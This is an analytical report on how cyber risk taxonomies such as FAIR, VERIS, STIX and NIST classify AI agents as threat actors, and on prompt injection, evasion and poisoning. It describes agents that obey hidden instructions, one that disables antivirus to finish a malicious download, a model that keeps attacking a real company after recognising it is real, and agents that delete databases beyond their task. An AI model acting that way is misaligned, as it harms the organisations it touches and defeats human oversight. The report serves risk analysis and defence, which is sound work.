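# AI agents as threat actors in cyber risk taxonomies, and the attacks on machine-learning systems listed with them

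## What a risk scenario contains and who counts as a threat actor

Cyber risk is the possibility of loss through an organisation's data and computer systems, such as stolen money, leaked records or a factory left idle by a software failure. To manage it, organisations need common terms for who might cause a loss, how they might cause it and how large the loss might be. Several bodies publish lists of these terms, called taxonomies. One of them, the FAIR Institute, promotes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that expresses cyber risk in money. *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Goyal, Scott and Tucker, 2025), a guide the Institute released in February of that year, lists ten types of threat actor, including criminals, government hackers, disgruntled employees and "AI agents".

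The guide also lists ways an attack can begin. Three of these are attacks on machine-learning systems: prompt injection (placing text in a language model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions), model evasion (altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output) and training data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train a model). This list is separate from the list of threat actors. A criminal gang with no AI of its own can poison training data, and an AI agent can enter a company's network using only a stolen password. Both lists help analysts write the risk scenario, a single sentence that fills one column of a risk register.

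### The register and the sentence

A risk register is a running record of what could go wrong and what the organisation is doing about it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a template with one row for each risk. The columns are for a description of the risk, its estimated likelihood and impact, the chosen response and its cost, the person responsible for the risk, and its current status. Registers for individual systems feed into department registers, which feed into a register for the whole enterprise. Executives use the enterprise register to weigh cyber risks against legal, financial and other risks and decide what to spend on each.

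That comparison depends on the description column. Goyal and colleagues give "Phishing is a big risk to our organization" as an example of a faulty entry. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to make people give up passwords or install harmful software. The entry names this technique but leaves out who is sending the messages, what the stolen passwords would give access to, and what the company would lose, so nobody can estimate how often the loss will happen or how large it will be. Goyal and colleagues assert, without offering a count, that most entries in today's registers have a fault of this kind. Many record a missing safeguard or an auditor's finding, such as accounts that lack a second login check. Quinn and colleagues make the same complaint about "I'm worried about floods", and rewrite it as a scenario in which a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods the data centre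 and damages critical file servers, and the company loses revenue while it cannot operate.

Goyal and colleagues build a scenario from four elements. The threat is whatever can act against an asset so as to cause a loss, and the asset is anything of value that can suffer in this way. The method is the particular route by which the threat reaches or affects the asset. The effect is the form that the loss takes for the business. Put together, they make a sentence:

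"[Threat] impacts [asset] via [method], causing [effect(s)]."

The phishing complaint then becomes a scenario in which cybercriminals (threat) impact company funds (asset) via a business email compromise that starts with phishing (method), causing a direct financial loss through fraud (effect). The criminals might trick a finance manager into revealing a mailbox password, then use the mailbox to send colleagues a payment instruction. An analyst can estimate how often criminals try this on similar companies, how often they succeed and how much they take, then use FAIR to calculate how often losses will occur and how much each will cost.

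An asset must have business value. Goyal and colleagues rarely accept a server as an asset by itself, because the value usually lies in the customer records on it or the billing process it runs. To describe an effect, the analyst first works out whether the event harms the asset's confidentiality (who can see it), integrity (whether it is correct) or availability (whether people can use it when they need it), and then translates that harm into a loss to the business. An earlier FAIR textbook left the method out of its tables of scenarios. Goyal and colleagues added it because two scenarios that differ only in method can carry quite different levels of risk and need different safeguards.

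Other versions of the sentence have slightly different parts. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) uses asset, threat, weakness and consequence, which makes the flaw that lets the threat in a separate part. The Open Group, the industry consortium that maintains a published standard of the method under the name Open FAIR, adds the party who bears the loss. In its *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020), the analyst describes the loss from the point of view of this "primary stakeholder". This is useful because a breach at a payment processor costs the processor and its customers different amounts.

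### Threats, actors, tools and weaknesses

A threat does not have to be a person. The example list of threat sources in NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* includes insiders, outsiders, software defects, system crashes, power cuts and natural disasters. Its motivation column has "accidental" or "intentional" for people and "n/a" for everything else. Quinn and colleagues also give a scenario without an attacker, in which construction work cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable and makes the company's financial systems inaccessible.

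"Threat actor" is usually the narrower term, though sources disagree on how much narrower. Goyal and colleagues first define both a threat and a threat actor as anything or anyone that can act against an asset and cause loss. They then add that "threat actor" generally refers to humans, because humans can have intent. The definition could include software, but the remark about humans seems to exclude it, even though "AI agents" appears on the list one page later. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* uses "threat agent" instead, and its definition explicitly includes objects and substances as well as humans.

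Tools and weaknesses are easier to keep apart from actors. Another of the bad register entries in the FAIR guide reads "Weak passwords could lead to account compromise." In the version that Goyal and colleagues prefer, an amateur hacker with automated tools impacts the executives' email archive via brute-force login attempts (guessing passwords until one works), causing exposure of company strategy. The hacker is the actor. The guessing program is a tool, and it belongs to the method. The weak password, which was the whole of the original entry, has disappeared from the sentence. It has not stopped mattering, because it makes the guessing more likely to succeed, but as Quinn and colleagues point out, a weakness does no harm until some threat exploits it. (The word "vulnerability" causes confusion here. Most security staff mean a flaw of this kind by it. In Open FAIR it is the probability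 that an attempt turns into a loss, for which the standard also allows the clearer word "susceptibility".)

Software that acts without a human operator is hard to classify as either a tool or an actor. The Open FAIR standard addressed it in 2021, before present-day AI agents existed. According to the standard, a tornado that meets a house will certainly act on it, so the question of whether contact will lead to an attack only makes sense for "thinking" threat agents. The answer depends on what the agent expects to gain, how much effort the attack will take and how likely it is to end in capture. Alongside humans and other animals, the standard counts "artificially intelligent Threat Agents, such as malicious programs" as thinking agents, adding in parentheses that such programs are extensions of their human creators. That description suits an ordinary computer virus, because its author considered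 these factors before releasing it, but it fits less well for a system that chooses its next step while it runs.

### Intent, and why analysts sort actors

Goyal and colleagues distinguish malicious actors, who intend harm, from accidental actors, who cause it unwittingly. Intent affects how much damage results. An employee with a grudge may send trade secrets straight to a competitor, whereas the same file leaked by mistake may never reach one. NIST also advises treating and monitoring accidental and intentional threats differently, and considering motivation when estimating likelihood.

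Many incidents involve both a malicious party and a person whom that party has fooled. For example, a criminal sends a phishing message to an administrator, who believes it and gives the criminal access. In such cases, Goyal and colleagues count the malicious party as the threat and the fooled person as part of the method.

Analysts sort actors into types because actors differ in intent, frequency and skill. Open FAIR analysts work with a "threat community", a group of actors who share key characteristics, and place its members on a percentile scale of capability from 0 to 100. Suppose a password policy would hold off attackers up to the 80th percentile. The Open Group would expect it to fail more often than not against a community whose members mostly sit around the 90th, but to do well against bored teenagers. The capability estimate also has to match the method in the scenario, since a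 network engineer may be expert at technical intrusion and hopeless at complicated accounting fraud. Sorting also guards against assuming that the attacker will be the most capable in the world, a habit the standard criticises.

How finely to sort threat actors is a matter of judgement. Goyal and colleagues consider "cyber threat actor" too vague for most purposes and the name of one particular hacking group too precise. Sources can disagree even when they use categories between these two. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, appears in both the FAIR guide and the NIST series. NIST attributes it to a capable cybercrime group seeking money, while Goyal and colleagues attribute it to North Korea's Lazarus Group, which they classify as a nation-state actor. An analyst who based frequency and skill estimates on the actor type would start with different figures depending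 on which document they used.

There is some evidence that AI is weakening the link between an actor's type and the danger it poses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified, by technique, cases of people using AI for cyber operations, drawn from a year of investigations at the AI developer Anthropic. They report patterns that conflict with the assumption that technical sophistication, or the breadth of an actor's techniques, is a good measure of risk. If a novice can use a model to make up for missing skill, an analyst can no longer infer much about capability from the label "amateur". The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) instead represent AI as an uplift, which can raise the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, their chance of success and the resulting harm.

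### AI agents, and three ways they can be behind a loss

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes more from examples than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, software adjusts the numbers inside the model, possibly billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. When the model is later used, a stage engineers call inference, these numbers normally stay fixed and the model turns new inputs into outputs, such as a spam filter's verdict on an email or a language model's text. Attackers can interfere with training through poisoning, or with a model already in use through prompt injection and evasion.

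An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as having at least one generative model (a model that produces text or other content) and "scaffolding", the software that lets the model operate tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line. An agent asked to settle a refund might read the customer's message, look up the order, check the policy and issue the payment, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A chatbot that only answers questions takes no such actions. Agents may run with little or no human oversight, and NIST notes that some contain several sub-agents with software to coordinate them.

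When an agent causes a loss, the first step is to establish who, if anyone, wanted the harm. A directed agent attacks because a person told it to. Forrester, an analyst firm, cites the China-linked group that ran an espionage campaign with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hijacked agent belongs to the victim, but an outsider has turned it against its owner. For example, a company's email assistant might read an incoming message, obey instructions hidden in it and forward confidential files to the sender. A self-directed agent causes harm that nobody ordered, by exceeding its task or making a mistake, as when a maintenance agent told to free up disk space deletes the customer database.

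NIST makes nearly the same distinctions. Its request for information separates attacks on agents, through hostile inputs, poisoned data or planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off), from harm caused by models that nobody has compromised. Such harm can come from specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. The request excludes the directed case, in which someone misuses agents to carry out cyberattacks. NIST offers these categories to invite comment and gives no incidents or rates for them.

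The threat named in the FAIR sentence differs across the three cases. When a person directs the agent, that person can be named as the threat, and the open question is whether to list the agent beside them or under method with the other tools. When an outsider hijacks the agent, the outsider is the threat and the agent is part of the method, if the rule about the fooled administrator extends to software. When the agent directs itself, no malicious party is behind it, so the agent is the obvious candidate for the threat, and the analyst must then choose an intent. "Accidental" fits the deleted database well enough. It fits less well when an agent switches off a security check that blocks its goal, because the agent disables the check on purpose, though not to do harm.

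## What the FAIR taxonomy says about AI agents

"AI agents" is the fifth of the ten threat actor types in the FAIR guide. Goyal and colleagues give each type a short definition and two or three examples. The table shortens the definitions and adds the trait each one is mainly based on.

| Actor type | Who or what belongs to it | Defining trait |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminals | People or groups who exploit weaknesses for profit | Motive |
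| Nation-state actors | Government-backed operatives who spy, disrupt or wage cyber warfare | Backing |
| Privileged insiders | Employees or contractors who misuse elevated access | Position |
| Non-privileged insiders | Staff, contractors or suppliers with limited access who contribute to a breach, deliberately or not | Position |
| AI agents | Autonomous or semi-autonomous AI systems open to malicious use | Kind of thing |
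| Hacktivists | People who attack to promote a cause or expose what they see as injustice | Motive |
| Cyber terrorists | People who cause fear, disruption or physical harm for terrorist ends | Motive |
| Script kiddies | Amateurs who rely on ready-made tools | Skill |
| Competitor-driven threat actors | Companies or hired hackers who steal a rival's secrets or disrupt its business | Motive |
| Disgruntled employees (saboteurs) | Employees who harm their employer out of grievance | Motive and position |

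The full definition describes AI agents as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that "can be used maliciously" to attack computers, exploit weaknesses automatically or tamper with a digital environment. It adds that human operators may control these systems, or that they may "operate independently within set parameters". The taxonomy's three examples are phishing bots that produce convincing messages and fake voices, malware that adapts as it runs to avoid detection, and AI systems that manipulate machine-learning models, for instance to fool facial recognition.

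### What the definition covers

The phrases "malicious use" and "set parameters" imply that someone is using the agent and that someone set its parameters. The definition therefore fits directed agents best, whether the operator approves every step or only picks the target. It also fits hijacked agents, though a little less closely, since an outsider is using the agent maliciously but its owner set the parameters. It fits self-directed agents least. When a maintenance agent deletes the customer database to free up disk space, nobody is using the agent maliciously, and it may well have gone outside its parameters.

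In another respect, the definition is too broad. It describes what somebody could do with a system, whereas the other nine definitions describe what people do or want. Almost any capable agent can be used maliciously, so under a literal reading the coding assistant on a developer's laptop is a threat actor before anyone has misused it. Analysts will presumably read "can be used" as "is used", since otherwise the type would include much of a company's own software.

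However, Goyal and colleagues do not apply their definitions strictly. They define privileged insiders as people who misuse their access for gain, sabotage or espionage, but their example of accidental intent is a privileged insider who leaks a file by mistake. An analyst could apply the definitions just as loosely to include a self-directed agent in the list.

The three examples for AI agents are generic descriptions, whereas each of the other nine types has at least one named group or recorded incident. The examples for cybercriminals include the ransomware gang LockBit, and those for non-privileged insiders include the 2020 Twitter hack, in which attackers manipulated employees. Some of the AI examples may not involve an agent. A program that only writes phishing messages for a criminal to send does not choose and carry out a series of actions. The third example, "adversarial AI attacks",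 names an attack, although the list calls for an attacker.

### Overlaps with the other types

AI agents are the only non-human type on the list, although the guide says that threat actors are generally human. *Expanding the FAIR Vision*, a later summary by Tucker, one of the guide's three authors, omits that remark and keeps only the broad definition of a threat, which can include software. The definition does not specify whether an analyst should record the agent's own intent or that of the person running it.

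The taxonomy also defines some types by motive and others by what the actor is, so one attack can fall under two types. If a gang uses an AI agent to steal from company accounts, the gang falls under cybercriminals and the agent falls under AI agents.

The human types overlap as well. DarkSide, the group that attacked the Colonial Pipeline, appears under cyber terrorists, although Goyal and colleagues note that its motive was financial. They list APT41 as a nation-state actor and describe it as known for both espionage and attacks for money. What seems to be a single case at Tesla in 2020 appears under both privileged insiders and disgruntled employees. In one of the guide's model scenarios, a thief of trade secrets is "a disgruntled employee (privileged insider)".

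That overlap does little harm, because both labels describe the same person. The employee's grudge helps explain why the theft might happen, and their access helps explain why it might succeed. The gang and its agent, however, are two different things with separate labels, and the gang is using the agent. If an analyst enters "AI agents" as the threat, the scenario loses the motive, which is the best clue to which assets the attacker wants and whether the loss will come from fraud, extortion or a leak. Entering "cybercriminals" keeps the motive, but the analyst then has to record the agent's speed and skill elsewhere in the scenario.

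There is still a reasonable case for a separate type. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a team worried about different attackers can write several scenarios that differ only in the threat, and compare how susceptible the company is to each. Such a team might well want to compare criminals who work by hand with criminals who run agents, but for that it needs to subdivide cybercriminals. The single label "AI agents" groups together agents run by thieves, spies and amateurs, which will probably differ in their goals and how often they attack.

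A teenager who has an agent do the technical work still fits the definition of a script kiddie, which mentions ready-made tools and a lack of expertise. However, Guru and colleagues' findings suggest that such an attacker may be more dangerous than the label implies.

Two of the guide's three examples of AI agents could equally be classed as methods, since phishing, deepfakes and malware all appear on its list of ways an attack can begin. An analyst could write that AI agents impact company funds via an account takeover that starts with phishing, or that cybercriminals impact company funds via an account takeover that starts with AI-written phishing. The second version is more useful because it names the criminals, who choose the victim, collect the money and, unlike the phishing bot, may be deterred by the prospect of arrest. A risk register that contains both versions may count the same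 loss twice.

### Applying the rule for malicious and accidental actors

The guide's rule for the fooled administrator treats the malicious party as the threat and the unwitting party as part of the method. An analyst can try the same rule on AI agents.

The closest match is a hijacked agent. The FAIR Institute's *Managing the Lethal Trifecta of Third-Party & Agentic AI Risk*, a summary of a panel discussion, describes how attackers took over roughly 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot. They claimed to own the accounts, and the bot changed the email addresses on the profiles without a human check. A help-desk worker could have fallen for the same lie. Under the rule, the attackers are the threat and the deceived bot is part of their method, which is account takeover.

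With a directed agent, the rule applies only if the agent counts as unwitting. It might count as unwitting if the operator has disguised the attack as an authorised security test. But a criminal could also run a model without safeguards and tell it plainly what to steal. An analyst who thinks software can have intent would then have two malicious actors, and the guide has no rule for that case. In practice, the criminal is probably still the threat, because the criminal chose the target and will keep the proceeds. The analyst can record the agent under method or mention it alongside the criminal, as in the guide's "hacker using automated tools".

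The rule does not help with a self-directed agent, which becomes the threat by default, with "accidental" as its intent. The rest of the taxonomy allows for this, since three of its ten method types (data corruption, system outage and data leakage) explicitly include accidents. The deleted database would become a scenario in which an AI agent impacts order processing via accidental data corruption, causing business interruption. An analyst could instead name the administrator who gave the agent permission to delete the database, as a privileged insider who made a mistake. This would direct attention to how the company grants access rather than to how the agent behaves. Goyal and colleagues give no reason to prefer either version.

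The label "AI agents" is therefore most useful for self-directed agents, although the definition fits them worst. It adds least for directed agents, because a person can already be named as the threat actor. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, makes a similar division. It uses "agentic attack vector" for an agent that an attacker exploits, and "agentic threat actor" for one that takes offensive action against its owner without being told to by its designers or an attacker.

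One of Irregular's laboratory scenarios falls between these two terms. An attacker who has broken into a company's chat system asks the backup agent to download a file that is actually malware, and antivirus software blocks the download. In some runs the agent refused to go further, but in at least one it disabled the antivirus protection and completed the download, although the attacker had asked only for the file. Under the FAIR rule, the attacker is the threat and the agent is part of the method. Irregular presents the agent as a threat actor because the agent itself decided to disable the protection. The FAIR classification is easier to use in a risk register, since an analyst can estimate how often attackers will try this. The description of the method should then record that the agent was able to disable a safeguard, or the scenario will leave out the weakness that the company most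 needs to fix.

Other publications from the FAIR Institute mostly do not place agents in the threat element. The Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* treats an organisation's own agent as a system to protect. In one of its case studies, the threat is an employee who asks a marketing agent for customer data that the employee should not see. The article directs analysts to a list of agent weaknesses from OWASP, a software security foundation, for wording scenarios, and does not mention the Institute's own taxonomy.

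The article's other case study is about an agent that scans suppliers for security flaws and emails them its findings. The article uses a single estimate, one bad outcome in every 200 scans, for either the model's own false statements or successful prompt injections. These need separate estimates, because the number of successful injections depends on how often attackers try, while the number of false statements depends on the model and how much work it does.

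In *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, Wan addresses an agent's bad decisions without naming a threat actor. FAIR-CAM is the Institute's model of how safeguards reduce risk, and one part of it covers "variance", which occurs when a safeguard stops working as intended. Wan proposes treating an agent's faulty decisions as variances to be detected and corrected. This avoids attributing intent to software, but it requires a standard of correct behaviour, and Wan concedes that there is no firm rule for when an agent's decision counts as a variance.

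### Three attacks that any actor can use

The FAIR taxonomy lists prompt injection, model evasion and training data poisoning as initial attack methods, so any of its ten actor types can use them, not only AI agents.

Goyal and colleagues count sixteen initial attack methods but discuss them in eight groups, without defining every one. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025), a summary from June of that year that fits the taxonomy on one page, names all sixteen. Apart from the three attacks on machine-learning systems, they are:

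- phishing, deepfakes and SIM swapping (taking over a victim's phone number);
- credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from other sites), brute-force guessing and abuse of privileges;
- exploitation of external applications and of remote services;
- malware, man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications) and supply chain attacks;
- physical access and USB drop attacks, which rely on planted memory sticks.

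In the guide's descriptions of the three attacks, the AI system is the target. The attacker manipulates an AI-powered system, gets a malicious input past an AI-driven security product, or tampers with a model's training data. The guide groups these as "AI and machine learning (ML)-based attacks", which could mislead a reader because it suggests that an AI system carries them out. A disgruntled employee with access to a training set could poison it, and a hacktivist could use prompt injection to make a company's chatbot insult its customers.

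The only link between the two lists is the third example under AI agents, an AI system that fools facial recognition, because fooling facial recognition is a form of model evasion. The example shows that an AI system can carry out such an attack, but it doesn't show who usually does.

A scenario that names an initial attack method still needs one of the ten main method types, such as data exfiltration (stealing data) or account takeover. A full scenario might read, "Cybercriminals impact patient records via data exfiltration that starts with prompt injection against the hospital's email assistant, causing an information privacy loss." The threat could instead be a nation-state actor or an AI agent, but the analyst would have to estimate the frequency again.

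Goyal and colleagues make the entry optional, but say it helps an analyst identify relevant safeguards, such as email filters against phishing, and estimate threat event frequency, because a company may have good records of how often a particular kind of attack occurs. However, the word "initial" fits some of the three attacks better than others. An outsider who wants to poison a company's private training data may have to break in first, perhaps with a stolen password. Someone who sends malware by email may need to evade an AI-based filter only after sending the phishing message. In both cases the attack on the model comes after the first step, so an analyst who records only that step will leave the attack on the model out of the scenario.

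### The status of the list

Goyal and colleagues call the taxonomy a first iteration, acknowledge that it leaves out a "long tail" of threats and methods, and expect organisations to expand it for their own use. The FAIR Institute's *Announcing a FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* invited comments and presented the guide as the first of at least three. The Institute planned to propose the taxonomy as a formal standard after receiving feedback.

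The one-page version of June 2025 kept all ten actor types, both kinds of intent and the sixteen initial attack methods. It renamed disgruntled employees "sabotage actors", which creates another overlap, since governments and hacktivists also commit sabotage. It also dropped the definitions and examples, so an analyst who has only this page will see "AI Agents" next to a choice between malicious and accidental intent, with no mention of malicious use. The analyst could then record a self-directed agent under that type without realizing that this stretches the category.

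The taxonomy does not appear to have become a standard since then. The Institute's Standards Committee would have to approve it first, and Tucker's *FAIR Standards Update* lists further criteria, including that a standard should set out non-negotiable principles and change about once a year at most. In a 2025 comparison with Open FAIR, Tucker described the scenario taxonomy as still in development and review. It is not among the companion standards that the FAIR Institute named that autumn in *Announcing the FAIR Cyber Risk Management Program (FAIR-CRMP) Standard v1.0*.

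The FAIR Institute's *Working Groups* page lists active groups on generative AI, third-party risk and the costing of losses, but none on risk scenarios. According to its *Standards Committee* page, the Institute is re-forming the committee under a new charter and has not yet announced its members. The February 2025 definition of AI agents therefore appears to be current, and to be guidance that organisations are free to change.

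## Where other frameworks place AI agents

Most other vocabularies for cyber threats don't list AI agents as actors. They list people and organisations, sometimes along with accidents and natural disasters, and class AI as a tool or technique. This works well enough when a person directs the agent, because that person can be listed as the actor. It works less well for the agents that broke into several companies in 2026, which nobody had told to attack a real target.

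### Vocabularies for incidents and intelligence

Verizon uses the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) to compare incidents reported by almost a hundred contributors. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 31,000 incidents, defines the threat actor as whoever is behind the event. Verizon's *VERIS Actors* groups threat actors by their position relative to the victim. External actors include criminal groups, lone hackers and governments. Internal actors are employees, contractors and interns, and partners are third parties that do business with the victim, such as suppliers and hosting companies.

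The external category also includes acts of God, "Mother Nature" and random chance. Since it isn't limited to people, it could in principle include software, and an analyst could record another company's AI agent as an external actor. The category would show where the agent came from but not that it was an AI.

VERIS does not count a supplier as an actor just because an attacker reached the victim through it. According to VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), an employee is also not an actor if their only part was a mistake that left an application open to someone else's attack. A hijacked agent resembles the supplier, so the outsider who hijacked it would be the actor, as under the FAIR rule for the fooled administrator.

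In its 2026 report, Verizon treats AI as something that actors use. The median threat actor sought AI help with 15 documented attack techniques, and some sought it with 40 or 50. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. Actors mostly used AI to do familiar things, which fits the description of AI as a tool. However, the incidents in the report end in October 2025, before the break-ins that nobody ordered. VERIS changes slowly. The README in its code repository lists version 1.3.2, although the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, has published mappings for version 1.3.7.

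Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a format in which organisations exchange intelligence, such as the addresses and habits of a hacking group. It has separate objects for threat actors, malware, tools and attack patterns, with links between them. A threat actor in STIX is an individual, group or organisation that the analyst believes to have malicious intent. *6.9 Threat Actor Label*, a copy of the list from version 2.0, has eleven types, including criminals, spies, activists and accidental insiders, although the last do not fit the definition's requirement of malicious intent. Version 2.1, the standard since June 2021, adds "unknown". *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), a draft set of corrections from the standards body OASIS, also adds "private-sector" but no type for AI.

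The vocabulary is open, so an analyst could write "ai-agent" there, though the recipient's software may not recognise it. STIX also has identity objects, whose classes include individual, group, organisation and system. The "system" class covers computer systems and could include an AI agent. But identity objects also describe victims, so giving the agent one does not mark it as a threat.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security logs and alerts, has the shortest list of threat actor types. Tenzir, a security data software company, documents six values in version 1.5.0: nation-state, cybercriminal, hacktivists, insider, "unknown" and "other". lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party rendering of the development version 1.9.0, has the same six. An AI agent would have to go under "other", and would fit poorly even there, because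 OCSF defines a threat actor as "an individual or group".

OCSF has a second object, "actor", for whatever performed an action in a log. It can be a user, an application, a service or a process, and lmodel includes a note that this actor is not the threat actor of a campaign. A log can therefore record that an AI agent deleted a file without identifying who is to blame. Most of the other vocabularies use one field for both whoever performed the action and whoever is responsible for it. That causes no problem when they are the same person, but with an AI agent the two may differ.

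ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, also has two places where an AI agent could be listed. Its "groups" are clusters of activity that analysts track under a common name, and its "software" entries are the malware and tools that groups use. A directed agent would normally be listed as software, but analysts can name a cluster before they know who is behind it, so an agent that left consistent traces might get a group name by default. ATT&CK describes how external adversaries behave, so it does not cover an organisation's own agent deleting a database by mistake. Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK also has no technique entries for autonomous orchestration. A software entry would therefore not record which decisions the agent made for itself.

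### Frameworks for assessing risk

The current version of NIST's guide to risk assessments, Special Publication 800-30, dates from 2012 and divides threat sources into four kinds. Adversarial sources are hostile individuals, groups, organisations and nation-states. Accidental sources are users and administrators who make mistakes. Structural sources are equipment and software that fail, and environmental sources are disasters and outages of outside infrastructure.

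A self-directed agent is software, so it would probably count as a structural source, but the guide's scales for those sources don't suit it. Analysts rate adversaries on their capability, intent and choice of targets, but they rate all other sources only on how widely the effects could spread. That is enough for a failing disk, but an agent that finds a weak password and logs in with it also has capability. An analyst who leaves capability out will probably misjudge which defences would stop the agent.

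The Cybersecurity Risk Foundation (CRF) has maintained its own list since 2015. CRF's *Threat Taxonomy* (2025) has eight types of actor, none of which is an AI: hacktivists, cybercriminals, nation-states, corporate spies, hobbyists, and malicious, careless and compromised insiders. The text also describes "Mother Nature" as a category of actor, but the table of actors omits it, and earthquakes and hurricanes appear among the threat activities.

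The compromised insider is an employee whose account an outside attacker is using. FAIR and VERIS analysts would name the outsider as the actor, but in CRF the actor is the employee. By analogy, a company's hijacked AI agent would also be an actor. This has some practical value, because the company can monitor its own accounts and agents without knowing who might take them over. But one theft may appear twice in a risk register, once under the criminals and once under the employee or agent they used.

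The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of AI risks that researchers have collected from published documents. For each risk, they record whether the main cause is a human, an AI or something else, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the AI is deployed. They routinely list an AI as the cause, which none of the security vocabularies do. But the repository covers all kinds of AI risk, including biased decisions and false information, so an AI listed as a cause is not necessarily attacking anything.

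*A double-edged bleeding edge*, a working taxonomy that the security company Sophos released in 2026, classifies attacks but not actors. It has two halves, malicious use of AI and attacks that target AI. Sophos divides malicious use by how much of the work the AI does. In "AI-generated" attacks, a model produces something, such as a script or a fake website, and a person takes over. In "AI-augmented" attacks, the model contributes while the attack is running, such as when malware requests its next commands from a language model. In "AI-orchestrated" attacks, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps.

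Hijacked agents and similar cases fall in the other half of the Sophos taxonomy, which includes a category for a coding agent that installs a poisoned software package while doing its normal work. Both halves involve an attacker, so neither has a category for a self-directed agent. Sophos calls the taxonomy unfinished and presents it as a quick way to label an incident before using a more detailed framework, such as ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

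| Framework | Can an AI be the actor? | Where AI goes otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| VERIS | Possibly, as an external, internal or partner actor, but the category does not identify it as an AI | Something the actor uses |
| STIX 2.1 | Not by definition, though users can add a type | Tool, malware or an identity of class "system" |
| OCSF | Not as a threat actor, except loosely under "other" | The separate "actor" object, for whatever performed the action |
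| NIST SP 800-30 | Not as an adversary; failing software can be a structural threat source | Part of an adversary's capability |
| ATT&CK | Not by design, though analysts could name a cluster of an agent's activity as a group | Software, or a capability that attackers obtain |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes, as the cause of a risk | Not needed |
| CRF 2025 | No entry; a hijacked agent resembles a compromised insider | Threat activities |
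| Sophos 2026 | The taxonomy has no actors | A level of AI involvement in the attack, or the attack's target |

### One break-in, recorded three ways

A case from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how much the choice of vocabulary matters. In a test, Anthropic asked a Claude model to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and a real company had a web address matching the fictional name. The model broke into the real company's systems, extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data.

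In VERIS, the victim can record most of the technical details: hacking through weak protections, a database, and a confirmed disclosure of data. The actor is external, assuming that the victim and Anthropic do no business with each other. Identifying that actor is harder. The people who left the connection open seem to fall under the rule about contributory mistakes, which removes them from the actor field because something else carried out the attack. That leaves the agent, which the analyst can categorize only as "external." An analyst who names the developer instead has to choose a motive. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014) includes "Not Applicable" for unintentional actions, which fits Anthropic's position. But the analyst would enter the same motive for an employee who left documents on a plane, even though the agent here was deliberately trying to break in.

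In STIX, an analyst could publish the network addresses and attack patterns so that other companies could search their own logs for them. The analyst could list the model as a tool and give Anthropic an identity as an organisation. Adding a threat actor object would be wrong under STIX's definition, because nobody involved had malicious intent. Without that object, recipients learn how the attack worked but have no actor to link it to. If the analyst adds one anyway to preserve the links, recipients may start looking for a hostile group that doesn't exist.

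In the MIT repository's scheme, the entity is AI. "Unintentional" is the natural choice for intent because it covers an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, although the break-in was unexpected only from the developer's point of view. Unlike the STIX record, this record shows that an AI caused harm nobody had asked for. It omits nearly everything a security team would need, including the weak protections and the stolen credentials. It also omits the human mistake over the internet connection, because the scheme records only one main cause.

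None of the three records has a field for what the agent took to be true. In all four runs of this test that reached the company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and judged its three incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (the harness is the software around a model that runs the test). An analyst who agrees will want test environments to be better isolated. One who is more troubled that the model continued after recognising that the system was real will also want changes to the model, and would have to explain why in a free-text note.

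### Why some people want a separate type

Several security companies already treat the AI itself as the actor. In July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig disclosed a ransomware attack by an agent it called JADEPUFFER. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Sysdig uses the term "Agentic Threat Actors" for AI systems that can conduct offensive operations independently. *Ransomware*, an entry in the security company WatchGuard's database, also names JADEPUFFER as the agentic threat actor. The FAIR Institute, in its list, and Irregular, which uses the term "agentic threat actor", also treat the AI as the actor.

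They argue in part that autonomy changes the attack enough to change the defence. An agent can try many routes at once and work without rest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The log of the attacker's actions had more than 17,000 events. Staff used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day. A defender who sees only "cybercriminal" in a scenario might plan for an intruder who works at human speed.

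This is a good reason to record autonomy, but it doesn't require adding a new actor. Sophos agrees that orchestrated attacks shorten the time between reconnaissance and action, and it ties the relevant defences to the type of attack. A risk analyst could likewise record autonomy in the method element of a FAIR scenario, by writing "via an agent-run intrusion".

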